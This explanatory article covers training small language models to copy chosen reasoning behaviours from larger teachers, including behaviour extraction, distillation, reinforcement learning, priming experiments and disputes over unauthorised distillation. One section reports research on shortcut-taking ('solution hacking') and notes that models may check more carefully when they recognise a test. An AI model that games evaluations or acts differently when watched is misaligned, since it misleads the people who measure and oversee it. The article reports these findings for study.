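# Training Small AI Models to Reproduce Behaviour Observed in Larger Ones

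## What it means to teach a small model what a larger one was seen to do

Developers of AI language models often want a small, cheap model to work the way a large one does. One way to do this is to read records of the large model attempting a set of test tasks, identify habits that seem to help it, and train or instruct the small model to show the same habits. The large model is the teacher and the small one is the student. A behaviour here is a recurring way of working that someone can name and recognise in a record, such as checking an intermediate result or dropping an approach that is failing.

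When a question needs several web searches, a large model might find a page that seems to hold the answer, then look for a second source before it commits, while a small model answers from the first page. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (Jin, Paladugu and Xiong, 2025) reports a gap of roughly this kind. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), validated its findings across sources in about 28% of its attempts. Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in about 72%, but on a different set of questions, so the comparison is loose.

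The developer wants the small model to check claims more often, and wants the checking to be useful. But the model can learn to write that it will verify a claim with another source and then ignore what it finds there. The central question about the whole practice is when a small model learns the behaviour itself rather than only its appearance.

### The five steps

The practice has five steps, and Jin and colleagues carried out all of them.

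1. Observe. They picked 500 questions at random from those that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly and Qwen3-1.7B had got wrong, and paired the two attempts at each.
2. Name. A language model explained, pair by pair, why one attempt succeeded and the other failed, and extracted the behaviours that had contributed to success. A stronger model merged the results into four: information verification, authority evaluation (deciding which source to trust when sources conflict), adaptive search (changing the search strategy in the light of earlier results) and error recovery. A manual review followed.
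3. Encode. A name does nothing to a student until the developer turns it into something that can act on the student. Jin and colleagues used demonstrations. They collected ten attempts per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash and kept the ones that showed all four behaviours. A developer can instead reward the student for showing the behaviour, or describe the behaviour in the instructions that the student receives with each task.
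4. Train. The student first imitated the demonstrations and then practised on its own, with a reward for right answers. Fine-tuning on chosen behaviours before such practice goes by the name of priming. (If the behaviour sits in the instructions, this step can drop out.)
5. Test. They scored the student on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers, and counted how often each behaviour appeared. The share of attempts that show a behaviour is its behaviour frequency.

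In practice, the order is less strict than the list suggests. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, chose their behaviours partly because expert human problem solvers use them, and then asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write solutions that displayed them. Jin and colleagues used demonstrations they had found rather than requested.

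### How training changes a model

A language model assigns probabilities to text. In *Lecture 1* of an online course on model training, Nathan Lambert explains that the model works on tokens, which are words or chunks of words, and produces a whole answer by repeatedly predicting the next token from those so far. The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies at the start. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines a trajectory for an agent, which is a model that acts through tools over many turns, as a system message and a task description followed by a sequence of pairs, each containing an action and the observation that the environment returned.

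Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example texts token by token. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the training procedure adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make this number, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the student gives to the demonstration's next token, given everything before it. A token to which the student gives a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token to which it gives one in a hundred adds 4.6, so training corrects the student most where it would probably have written something else. For agent trajectories, *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) sets out the standard recipe, in which the sum includes only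 the tokens that the teacher wrote. It skips the tool results, so the student learns to write search queries but not search results.

*RASFT* (2026) points out that the formula applies the same imitation pressure along the whole demonstration. This matters for teaching behaviours. The sentence in which the teacher decides to consult a second source, for example, might take up thirty tokens in a trajectory of several thousand, and the loss gives those thirty no extra weight. The loss also doesn't depend on whether the check changed the answer. Fine-tuning trains the small model to reproduce the teacher's wording, so anything it learns about the purpose of that wording is a by-product.

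Reinforcement learning trains the student on several of its own attempts at a task. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a model with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right, and put no constraint on how it reasoned. Their algorithm, GRPO, which Jin and colleagues also used, weights each attempt relative to the others at the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a student gets four of 16 attempts right, each right attempt receives a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and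 the student learns nothing from the question.

A final answer is easy to check when it is a number, but a name or sentence can be phrased in many ways, so developers usually have a judge model check it. A judge model is a language model that scores or labels another model's output. Jin and colleagues used judges to mark final answers right or wrong and to decide whether each trajectory showed each behaviour, so the behaviour frequencies above depend on the accuracy of the judges' labels.

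Reinforcement learning and imitating a teacher have opposite weaknesses. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, where a player finds out only at the end whether they won. Imitating a teacher is more like watching a grandmaster, where every move is informative but the positions are ones a novice rarely reaches.

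### Copying everything and copying something

Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation, a word with two meanings. In the technical sense, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 7*, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. In the everyday sense, the student learns by supervised fine-tuning on text that the teacher produced. Companies that sell access to their models rarely expose the full probabilities, so outsiders mostly use the everyday kind.

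Ordinary distillation trains the small model on the teacher's output, either unfiltered or filtered for correct answers. Teaching selected behaviours means filtering, requesting or rewarding output according to how the work was done. Jin and colleagues built three kinds of training set from the same pool of Gemini trajectories: unfiltered, filtered for correct answers, and filtered for behaviour. Each set had about 20,000 steps, and the make-up of the web-search sets shows how much the filter changes the training data.

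| Training set | Verification | Authority evaluation | Adaptive search | Error recovery | Right answers | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | 71.7% | 42.2% | 52.3% | 36.2% | 40.0% | 4.6 |
| Correct answers only | 85.7% | 52.2% | 53.2% | 28.0% | 100% | 3.9 |
| All four behaviours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 49.8% | 6.8 |

The error-recovery column shows that keeping only correct answers makes recovery rarer than in a random sample, presumably because many successful attempts contain no mistakes. A student trained on them has fewer examples of mistakes and repairs to learn from. Filtering by behaviour makes recovery more common than in a random sample, but half the answers in the resulting set are wrong. It also favours longer attempts, since a short one has little room to show four behaviours. Comparing students trained on these sets therefore partly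 compares short demonstrations with long ones.

Selection by trajectory is also imprecise, because the developer controls only the mix of demonstrations. The student still imitates every token of those that pass the filter, including the teacher's turns of phrase and anything else the judge was not asked to look for.

### Why developers select

Small models are cheaper to run, easier to update, and can stay on a user's own machine when privacy or security requires it. Teaching them good behaviour by trial and error is expensive because the developer also pays for the failed attempts. The technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that the reinforcement learning run in which its large model developed its reasoning habits took 101,000 GPU hours, while producing the fine-tuning data took 5,000. Once a teacher model has the habits, recording them costs much less than developing them did, so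 a developer with a fixed training budget has reason to spend it on trajectories where the habits appear.

Trial and error may also fail outright in a small model because, as Gandhi and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that appear in successful attempts. They gave two models of about 3 billion parameters the same training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both did poorly at first, but Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B finished at about 60% accuracy and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B at about 30%. Before training, Qwen was already verifying its results and backtracking, while Llama hardly did either. Rare behaviours are hard to amplify. For example, if a student checks its work in one attempt out of 200, a batch of 16 attempts will contain a check only about 8% of the time, and the reward can favour checking only if that attempt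 also ends in a right answer.

A small model may sometimes show these behaviours without being taught them. Qwen3-1.7B verified in 28% of its web-search attempts before Jin and colleagues trained it with an outcome reward. After training, verification fell to 25% and error recovery fell from 40% to 11%, while the model's score on one benchmark rose from 15.3 to 26.1. So a small model can improve considerably while showing these behaviours less often. The case for teaching them depends on whether the student improves even more with them, which has to be tested by experiment.

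Results on distillation in general agree, though the size of the advantage varies widely. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) collects AI companies' reported comparisons between small models distilled from a stronger one and counterparts trained only with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's distilled model averaged 71.55, against 58.45 for its counterpart. The French company Mistral reported 60.71 against 58.91. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the limited capacity of models with under about 10 billion parameters, a common boundary for "small".

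The remaining reason is control, since a student that copies everything picks up habits nobody wanted. According to Lambert's post *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude because they were trained on Claude's text and picked up the name along with the reasoning. A developer who lists the wanted behaviours in advance can at least measure whether the training data contain them, and can leave out habits of the teacher that the student should not have.

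### From ChatGPT imitations to agent distillation

The current practice grew out of work in 2023, when researchers fine-tuned open models on the outputs of OpenAI's systems and released the results under names such as Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala. The data sets were small (Alpaca's held about 52,000 prompts), yet Vicuna's developers put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that such models reproduced ChatGPT's style much better than its accuracy. The paper also distinguished broad imitation of everything a model does from local imitation of one task, which was far more successful. The "specific behaviour" in the paper was answering factual questions, which is more a subject than a way of working, but the paper already contained the idea of deliberately copying less.

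Orca, a Microsoft model of the same year, trained on explanation traces, in which the teacher set out how it had reached an answer, so the student copied the reasoning as well as the answer. The method became prominent in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Its precursor, R1-Zero, was trained with an outcome reward and began writing longer answers in which it verified steps and tried alternatives. The count of words such as "wait", "check" and "mistake" rose five- to sevenfold during training. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples. It copied whole outputs rather than selected behaviours, but its work gave other researchers a reason to ask which parts of those long traces were responsible for the results. As the focus of copying shifted towards reasoning, the training examples became much longer. Lambert estimates about 200 tokens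 per prompt for Alpaca and more than 8,000 for OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning data set from 2025. Meanwhile, companies with closed models stopped returning the full reasoning, which pushed developers towards open teachers.

By 2026 attention had shifted to agents. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) counted 47 papers on distillation for tool-using agents in the 90 days from 25 June to 22 September, many of them on variants of on-policy distillation, in which the teacher corrects the student's own attempts. Lambert argues that distillation now matters mainly for introducing reasoning behaviours before reinforcement learning, and that it contributes a shrinking share of a model's final performance as the amount of reinforcement learning grows. If that is right, distillation now consists largely of teaching selected behaviours.

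*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the field by where the student stores what it learns from the teacher. This can be in the model's parameters, in artifacts (reusable objects outside the model, such as memories, scripts and written skills) or in the harness, the program that runs the model and controls when to call tools, retry or verify. The survey counts only lasting changes, which excludes advice that helps with one task and then disappears.

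Their running example is a coding agent that has to adapt a program to a new version of a library. It reproduces the failure, patches too broadly, sees the full test suite fail, rolls the patch back and makes a smaller repair. The patch is useless elsewhere, but the strategy is worth keeping: reproduce the failure first, keep edits local, run the narrow tests and then the full suite, and roll back if something breaks. A developer can fine-tune a student on trajectories that follow this strategy, or write the strategy into a skill file, a page of instructions that the student loads with later tasks. A harness could also run the full test suite after every edit, whether or not the model calls for it, which would leave the student's parameters unchanged.

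## Finding and naming behaviours in a larger model's evaluation records

A single trajectory from a capable model can run to thousands of words, most of them specific to the question, so researchers now use language models for much of the reading. Jin and colleagues published the prompts they used, which makes their procedure easy to follow and criticise.

### From 500 pairs of attempts to four behaviours

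Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-1.7B ran in the same simple program. At each step the model wrote its reasoning, then either searched the web, summarised the history so far to save space, or answered. The record of each attempt contained the reasoning, the queries and the search results. The 500 pairs, each with a success by Gemini and a failure by Qwen, then went through three prompts.

1. Comparison. A judge model received the question, both trajectories and their marks, and had to explain in detail why one attempt succeeded and the other failed.
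2. Extraction. The next prompt contained only that explanation, without the trajectories. It asked for the behaviours that had led to success, worded so that a reader could verify them unambiguously.
3. Consolidation. The last prompt asked a model to merge the resulting lists, remove duplicates, discard narrow or overly specific items and keep those that applied broadly.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did the comparison and the extraction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did the consolidation. The teacher was therefore explaining its own successes, using a prompt that stated which attempt had succeeded. The extraction step could not detect a wrong explanation because its input did not include the trajectories. The final manual review confirmed that the behaviours recurred across successful trajectories, but it did not establish how often they also occurred in failed ones.

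The paper illustrates each of the four behaviours with a passage of reasoning:

- Information verification: the model sets out to confirm that a quotation matches the article it supposedly comes from, and picks distinctive words from the quotation to find the passage.
- Authority evaluation: the model looks for the US Geological Survey's own reports or databases because they should have the most reliable data.
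- Adaptive search: the model considers that the search engine may have indexed a quotation imperfectly, or that the user may have misquoted it, and changes the query.
- Error recovery: the model notices that it put an irrelevant name, Teresa Teng, into its previous query, and takes it out.

Jin and colleagues counted the behaviours by giving a judge model fuller definitions and asking for a yes or no on each behaviour. Some of the definitions are broad. Verification includes basing a conclusion explicitly on the information found, which a competent search agent does much of the time. Giving up on an unproductive query can count as both adaptive search and error recovery. A single instance in the trajectory is enough for a yes, so longer attempts have more chances of getting one. If the task gave no occasion for a behaviour, the judge had to answer no.

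How often a behaviour appears depends on the questions as well as the model. Error recovery appeared in 36.2% of the random sample of Gemini's web-search attempts, but in only 4.3% of a similar sample on multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several documents. The multi-hop attempts were also shorter, averaging 2.5 steps against 4.6, so Gemini presumably had fewer errors to recover from.

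To check generality, Jin and colleagues counted the behaviours in four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B) on three benchmarks: WebWalkerQA (finding information by moving through websites), GAIA (tasks for a general assistant) and Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult academic questions). Models that showed the behaviours more often scored higher, which they describe as a strong correlation that holds across the benchmarks. But two of the models are large and capable and two are small, so almost anything that large models do more often would correlate with the scores in this comparison.

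### Words, judgements and episodes

Judge labels are one of several ways to code a trajectory, and counting words takes the least compute. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, treated a response as reflective if it contained any of 17 terms, such as "wait", "recheck" or "think again". In outputs from DeepSeek's R1 models, "wait" accounted for about 97% of the hits. *ReflCtrl* (2025) splits the reasoning at blank lines and labels a piece as reflection if it contains a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". The researchers validated these labels with a judge model.

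Keyword lists produce both false positives and false negatives. An answer to a word problem about a bus stop can contain "wait" without any checking, and a model can redo a sum without using a listed word. The lists also work better for some models than others. Zhu and colleagues found reflection in only 0.6% of the answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model without reasoning training, gave to a set of maths problems, and its wording differed somewhat from that of models with such training. When they gave it the opening of another model's reasoning, cut off just before that model reflected, Qwen reflected in 18.6% of cases. A model that can produce a behaviour may therefore show it rarely because it seldom reaches a point that prompts it.

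Raw counts also rise with the length of the text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces part of the growth in response length under GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, to a bias in how the algorithm adjusts for length. Responses kept getting longer even when the reward had nearly stopped improving, and models trained with a corrected version of the algorithm gave much shorter wrong answers. When the count of words like "wait" rises during training, as it did in R1-Zero, some of the increase may come from longer responses.

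A keyword doesn't show whether the check achieved anything, which is the more serious limitation for teaching. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) sampled 500 maths problems and used a judge model to decide whether each reflection merely affirmed the reasoning before it. Some of these affirmations came after the model had already given the right answer. A keyword count doesn't distinguish them from reflections that catch a mistake.

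A judge model can respond to meaning, so it can recognise behaviours that have no telltale word, such as weighing two sources against each other. The details it misses depend on the question the developer asks. Jin and colleagues collected one yes-or-no label per trajectory, so they could not tell a trajectory with one check from a trajectory with ten, or a check made before the answer from one made after it. They also report no comparison with human labels, so the judge's error rate is unknown.

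*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) labels every sentence instead. Its scheme comes from Alan Schoenfeld, who in the 1980s studied recordings of students and mathematicians thinking aloud while solving problems. He divided the work into episodes: reading the problem, analysing it, planning, exploring possible approaches, implementing one and verifying the result. Monitoring, which means keeping track of one's own progress, was added later. Li and colleagues added an eighth episode for stating the final answer.

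The researchers collected 1,500 responses from 15 models to 100 olympiad-level maths problems, about 411,000 sentences in total. People labelled 7,067 of these sentences by hand, and the researchers tested four models against those labels. GPT-5 matched the human labels most often, on 86% of sentences. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 then labelled the remaining sentences, using a guidebook of definitions and the preceding sentences as context.

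Labelling each sentence preserves the order in which behaviours occur. In models with visible reasoning, reading and analysis dominate the beginning, implementation peaks in the middle, and verification increases towards the end. These models often alternate between exploration and monitoring or verification, which models without reasoning training do much less often.

The labels still don't show whether a step is done well. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the small models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs, uses 11.4% of its tokens for verification, against 10.2% for R1, and the rest of its profile is similar. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that distillation transfers the structure of reasoning as well as answers. But R1 is hundreds of times larger and far more capable, so a student can divide its tokens among the steps much as its teacher does and still do each step worse.

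The amount of verification a model does is also a poor guide to how much the problem requires. Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode spent 56% of its tokens on verification on easy school-level problems, compared with 11% on the olympiad problems. A developer who observed it only on the easy set would conclude that it spends most of its tokens checking its work.

### Does the behaviour cause the success?

Suppose that Gemini verifies more often than Qwen and also gets more questions right. Verification may be the reason for its success, but Gemini also knows more facts, writes better queries and understands pages better, and any of these could explain both its success and its tendency to verify. The 500 pairs can't separate these explanations because Gemini succeeded and Qwen failed in every pair. Pairs with the opposite result might have shown Gemini verifying diligently and still getting the answer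 wrong.

The judge's explanations don't solve this. If a language model is given a right attempt and a wrong one, labelled as such, it will produce a reason for the difference. The reason may be correct, but the procedure has no test that could reject it.

Li and colleagues compared right and wrong answers directly, using 500 responses from five open reasoning models. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. The features were response length, the share of text in each episode, and how often each episode followed each of the others. A larger share of verification was associated with right answers (a weight of +0.21), but verification immediately after exploration was associated with wrong ones (−0.45). Exploration followed by monitoring had the largest positive weight (+0.41), and a large overall share of exploration had the largest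 negative one (−0.54). They suggest that verifying straight after exploring means checking an idea before it has become a coherent hypothesis.

If the association holds up, a developer would need to teach a model when to verify its work, not just to verify it. But the analysis pools five models and 100 problems of varying difficulty. Hard problems lead to more exploration and more wrong answers, which could give exploration a negative weight even if it helps.

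A cleaner comparison would use successes and failures of the same model on the same question, so that neither ability nor difficulty varies. Jin and colleagues had suitable material in Gemini's ten attempts at each training question. They did not report that comparison, but their figures allow a rough version that holds the model constant. Say a behaviour appears in a share $a$ of all attempts and a share $r$ of right ones, and a share $p$ of all attempts are right. Its share among wrong attempts is then

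$$w = \frac{a - p\,r}{1 - p}$$

For error recovery on web-search questions, $a$ is 36.2%, $r$ is 28.0% and $p$ is 40.0%, which gives 41.7% for wrong attempts. The table shows the results of the same calculation for all four behaviours. The figures for wrong attempts are estimates because the right attempts come from a separate sample of the same pool.

| Behaviour in Gemini's attempts | Web search, right | Web search, wrong | Multi-hop, right | Multi-hop, wrong |
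| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information verification | 86% | 62% | 95% | 90% |
| Authority evaluation | 52% | 36% | 26% | 35% |
| Adaptive search | 53% | 52% | 25% | 26% |
| Error recovery | 28% | 42% | 3% | 7% |

Only verification is more common in right attempts on both kinds of question. Adaptive search is about equally common in right and wrong attempts, and error recovery is more common in wrong ones. This doesn't mean that recovering from errors is harmful, because harder questions cause more mistakes, which lead to both more recoveries and more wrong answers. Only a comparison within each question would remove that effect. Within the strong model, the table shows no consistent link with success for three of the four behaviours, so much of the case for them rests on comparing a strong model with a weak one.

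Even comparing attempts at the same question would leave some doubt about whether a behaviour helps. In one attempt, the first search might happen to return the right page, so Gemini answers correctly with nothing to recover from, while another attempt is harder. Testing whether the behaviour helps requires changing how often it occurs and measuring the effect on results, as Jin and colleagues later did by training students on it.

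### Habits that only pay off in tests

Evaluation records are convenient because the questions have known answers, so a program can sort successes from failures. But a model can reach the right answer without doing the work the question was meant to require. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call this solution hacking. They define it as reaching the right answer while replacing the reasoning under test, at an essential step, with a shortcut that doesn't establish the answer independently.

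In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidate sequences until one matched. The answer was correct, but the model had used a local numerical search instead of the number theory that the problem was supposed to test. Ren and colleagues consider trying candidates legitimate if the problem is suited to it and the model covers all the possibilities.

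Shortcuts are much more common on hard problems. Ren and colleagues flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition-level problems and 37.4% of solutions on Humanity's Last Exam, one of the benchmarks in Jin and colleagues' frequency check. Across eleven models, the share of answers counted as correct that came from shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 44.1% for the much weaker GPT-4.1.

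This matters for naming behaviours because one common shortcut is to guess an answer and then check it against the conditions in the question. A judge looking for verification could easily label that as verification, and a pipeline that compares successes with failures could recommend it. It works best when answers are short and easy to check, as they tend to be in benchmarks. Outside a test, a user's question may not contain enough conditions to expose a wrong guess. (A student can also inherit outright cheating from its teacher, which is a separate problem.)

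Ren and colleagues had experts with doctorates label 300 solutions as shortcuts or clean, then built a detector from the majority vote of three strong models. It agreed with the experts 75% of the time, missed 39% of the shortcuts they had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues regard their shortcut rates as lower bounds because the detector flagged slightly fewer solutions than the experts did. That is reasonable for the hardest problems, but at these error rates false alarms outnumber misses wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions are shortcuts, so the figures for the best models could be too high.

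The researchers also told three strong models not to take shortcuts and let them say when they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest version of the instruction, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. A developer could collect a teacher's trajectories under an instruction like this and lose few of the properly solved ones.

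A model may also recognise that it is being tested and check its work more carefully than it would for an ordinary user. Sorting the records by right and wrong answers would not reveal this. Developers who have records of ordinary use can count the same behaviours there and see whether they are as frequent.

### What an outsider can see

Everything so far assumes that the developer can read the teacher's reasoning. This is true for open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and for a company studying its own model. Companies that sell access to closed models usually return only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning. Li and colleagues' results indicate how much this conceals. They applied their labels to whatever text was available from each of the 15 models, and the results for six of them are below.

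| Model | Text available | Implementing | Exploring | Verifying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning and answer | 36.4% | 9.2% | 10.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reasoning and answer | 34.4% | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4o | Answer (no reasoning mode) | 40.8% | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| Phi-4 | Answer (no reasoning mode) | 64.1% | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| o3-mini | Answer only | 35.3% | 1.0% | 4.7% |
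| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answer only | 52.3% | 0.4% | 6.8% |

OpenAI's o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are reasoning models, but their visible text contains almost no exploration, much like that of models without reasoning training. This is probably because they write the answer after discarding their false starts. A developer who looked for behaviours in this text would miss many of those that distinguish a reasoning model, and the text would provide few examples of them for training a student model.

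More is visible when a model runs as an agent, because a developer who runs a closed model inside their own program sees every search query and tool call, even if the reasoning is hidden. They can see that a query changed, even if they can't see why. This helps with a study like the one by Jin and colleagues, who used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the teacher. Their trajectories include text marked as the model's thinking, but Jin and colleagues don't say whether it is the raw reasoning or a summary from Google. If it is a summary, the student learned from a description of the teacher's reasoning rather than the reasoning itself.

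### The dispute over unauthorised distillation

Hidden reasoning is valuable enough that competitors have gone to some trouble to extract it, according to several US companies and government bodies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies.

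Two of the techniques Anthropic describes are directly relevant to copying behaviours. In one, DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. This produces plausible reasoning to train on, but it may not match the reasoning that led to the response. In the other, Claude graded answers against a rubric (a list of criteria) so that its scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A student trained this way learns from the teacher's judgement of its work and need not copy the teacher's text.

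The US government took up the accusation in a memo that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent to federal agencies on 23 April. The memo described deliberate campaigns on an industrial scale, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said, according to TechRadar, that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

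In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies name six companies, the three that Anthropic had named plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and describe distillation as the core of their development strategy. They also say the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns.

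In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, both after that period, and R1 had already come out in January. The error is a reason for caution about the advisory's specifics, though it doesn't disprove the wider accusation.

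In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects article responding to Anthropic's post, Nathan Lambert doubts that distillation matters as much as the accusers suggest. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for training a language model, but the other two campaigns could have been useful. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would have produced 150 to 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, came to about 20 billion.

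Even so, Lambert doesn't think distillation is crucial to these companies' results. A teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse for reasons that are hard to predict, and large-scale reinforcement learning requires the student's own attempts, which no other model can supply. The September advisory, which came later, alleges a wider operation but mostly documents who extracted what. How much the extracted data improved the Chinese models remains unknown. Measuring this would require training the same model with and without the data, which only the accused companies could do.

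The accusations have also encouraged defences that affect anyone studying a closed model from outside. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting a model's reasoning before the user sees it, either to make the text less useful for training a copy or to leave a mark that the owner can later detect in the copy, while keeping the answers correct. The three US agencies likewise recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers.

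Where a company uses such a defence, the reasoning an outsider reads may be coherent and lead to the right answer but still misrepresent how the model works. A judge model comparing successes with failures could not detect this. Developers looking for behaviours to teach therefore have a strong reason to prefer an open teacher, whose full reasoning they can generate and read, even when a closed model scores higher.

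## Teaching a behaviour through selected demonstrations

Priming means fine-tuning a student on demonstrations of chosen behaviours before reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The demonstrations get the student to start showing the behaviours, and the reward for right answers determines whether it continues.

### Why fine-tuning comes first

Reinforcement learning can only amplify what the student already does in some attempts, and a short calculation shows how much the starting frequency matters. Suppose the behaviour appears in a share $f$ of the student's attempts at a question. Attempts with it succeed with probability $p_1$ and attempts without it with probability $p_0$, so the average success rate is $\bar{p} = f p_1 + (1-f)p_0$. Under GRPO, with $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards in a large group, the net weight on attempts that show the behaviour, per attempt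 sampled, is

$$\frac{f\,(p_1 - \bar{p})}{\sigma} = \frac{f(1-f)(p_1 - p_0)}{\sigma}$$

The weight is zero when the frequency $f$ is zero. The factor $f(1-f)$ is about 0.005 when $f$ is 0.5% and 0.25 when $f$ is 50%. If $\sigma$ stays the same, demonstrations that raise $f$ from 0.5% to 50% make the training signal about fifty times as strong.

The factor $p_1 - p_0$ is just as important. A behaviour that helps becomes more common, one that wastes effort becomes rarer, and one that makes no difference is neither reinforced nor discouraged. This gives priming a safeguard that imitation alone lacks. If the student has learned only the wording of a check, reinforcement learning won't strengthen its checks because they don't raise its success rate. The safeguard is imperfect because the weight applies to the whole attempt, so an empty phrase that usually accompanies a useful check is reinforced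 as much as the check.

### The Countdown experiments

Gandhi and colleagues tested priming on Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They chose the game because success depends more on searching well than on knowing mathematics. They trained both students, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for 250 steps with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to GRPO. At around step 30, Qwen's answers abruptly became much longer and more accurate, while Llama showed few of the behaviours at any point. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at 30%.

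Greater size doesn't guarantee these behaviours. Llama-3.1-70B, more than twenty times larger than either student, showed them more often overall than the small Llama but still rarely backtracked. A developer looking for demonstrations therefore needs a model that shows the right behaviours, whether or not it is larger.

To test whether four behaviours caused the difference between Qwen and Llama, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write demonstrations of them: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (breaking the problem into intermediate targets) and backward chaining (working back from the target number). One set of demonstrations contained all four behaviours, one contained only backtracking, and three each combined backtracking with one other behaviour. For each set, they told Claude to use the chosen behaviours and avoid the others. Each set covered 1,200 games, and 1,000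 of these were used for training.

Two further sets were controls. One had empty reasoning, and the other had placeholder tokens the same length as the reasoning in the set with all four behaviours. The researchers also made a version of the four-behaviour set that contained only wrong solutions.

After reinforcement learning, both students improved substantially with every demonstration set that contained backtracking, and the primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Llama stayed at about 30–35% with either control set, so longer output alone was not enough. Demonstrations with empty reasoning harmed Qwen, which stopped using behaviours it had shown before. Llama did equally well whether the demonstrations ended in correct or incorrect solutions.

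Reinforcement learning also strengthened backtracking and verification in Llama primed with all four behaviours, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. But either of the declining behaviours persisted when the demonstrations paired it with backtracking alone. This would be expected if the reward applies to whole attempts and a less useful behaviour can survive alongside a useful one.

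Midway through training, unprimed Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it dropped the remarks and tried combinations until one matched. A count of verification phrases would have fallen even though the model was still comparing each result with the target.

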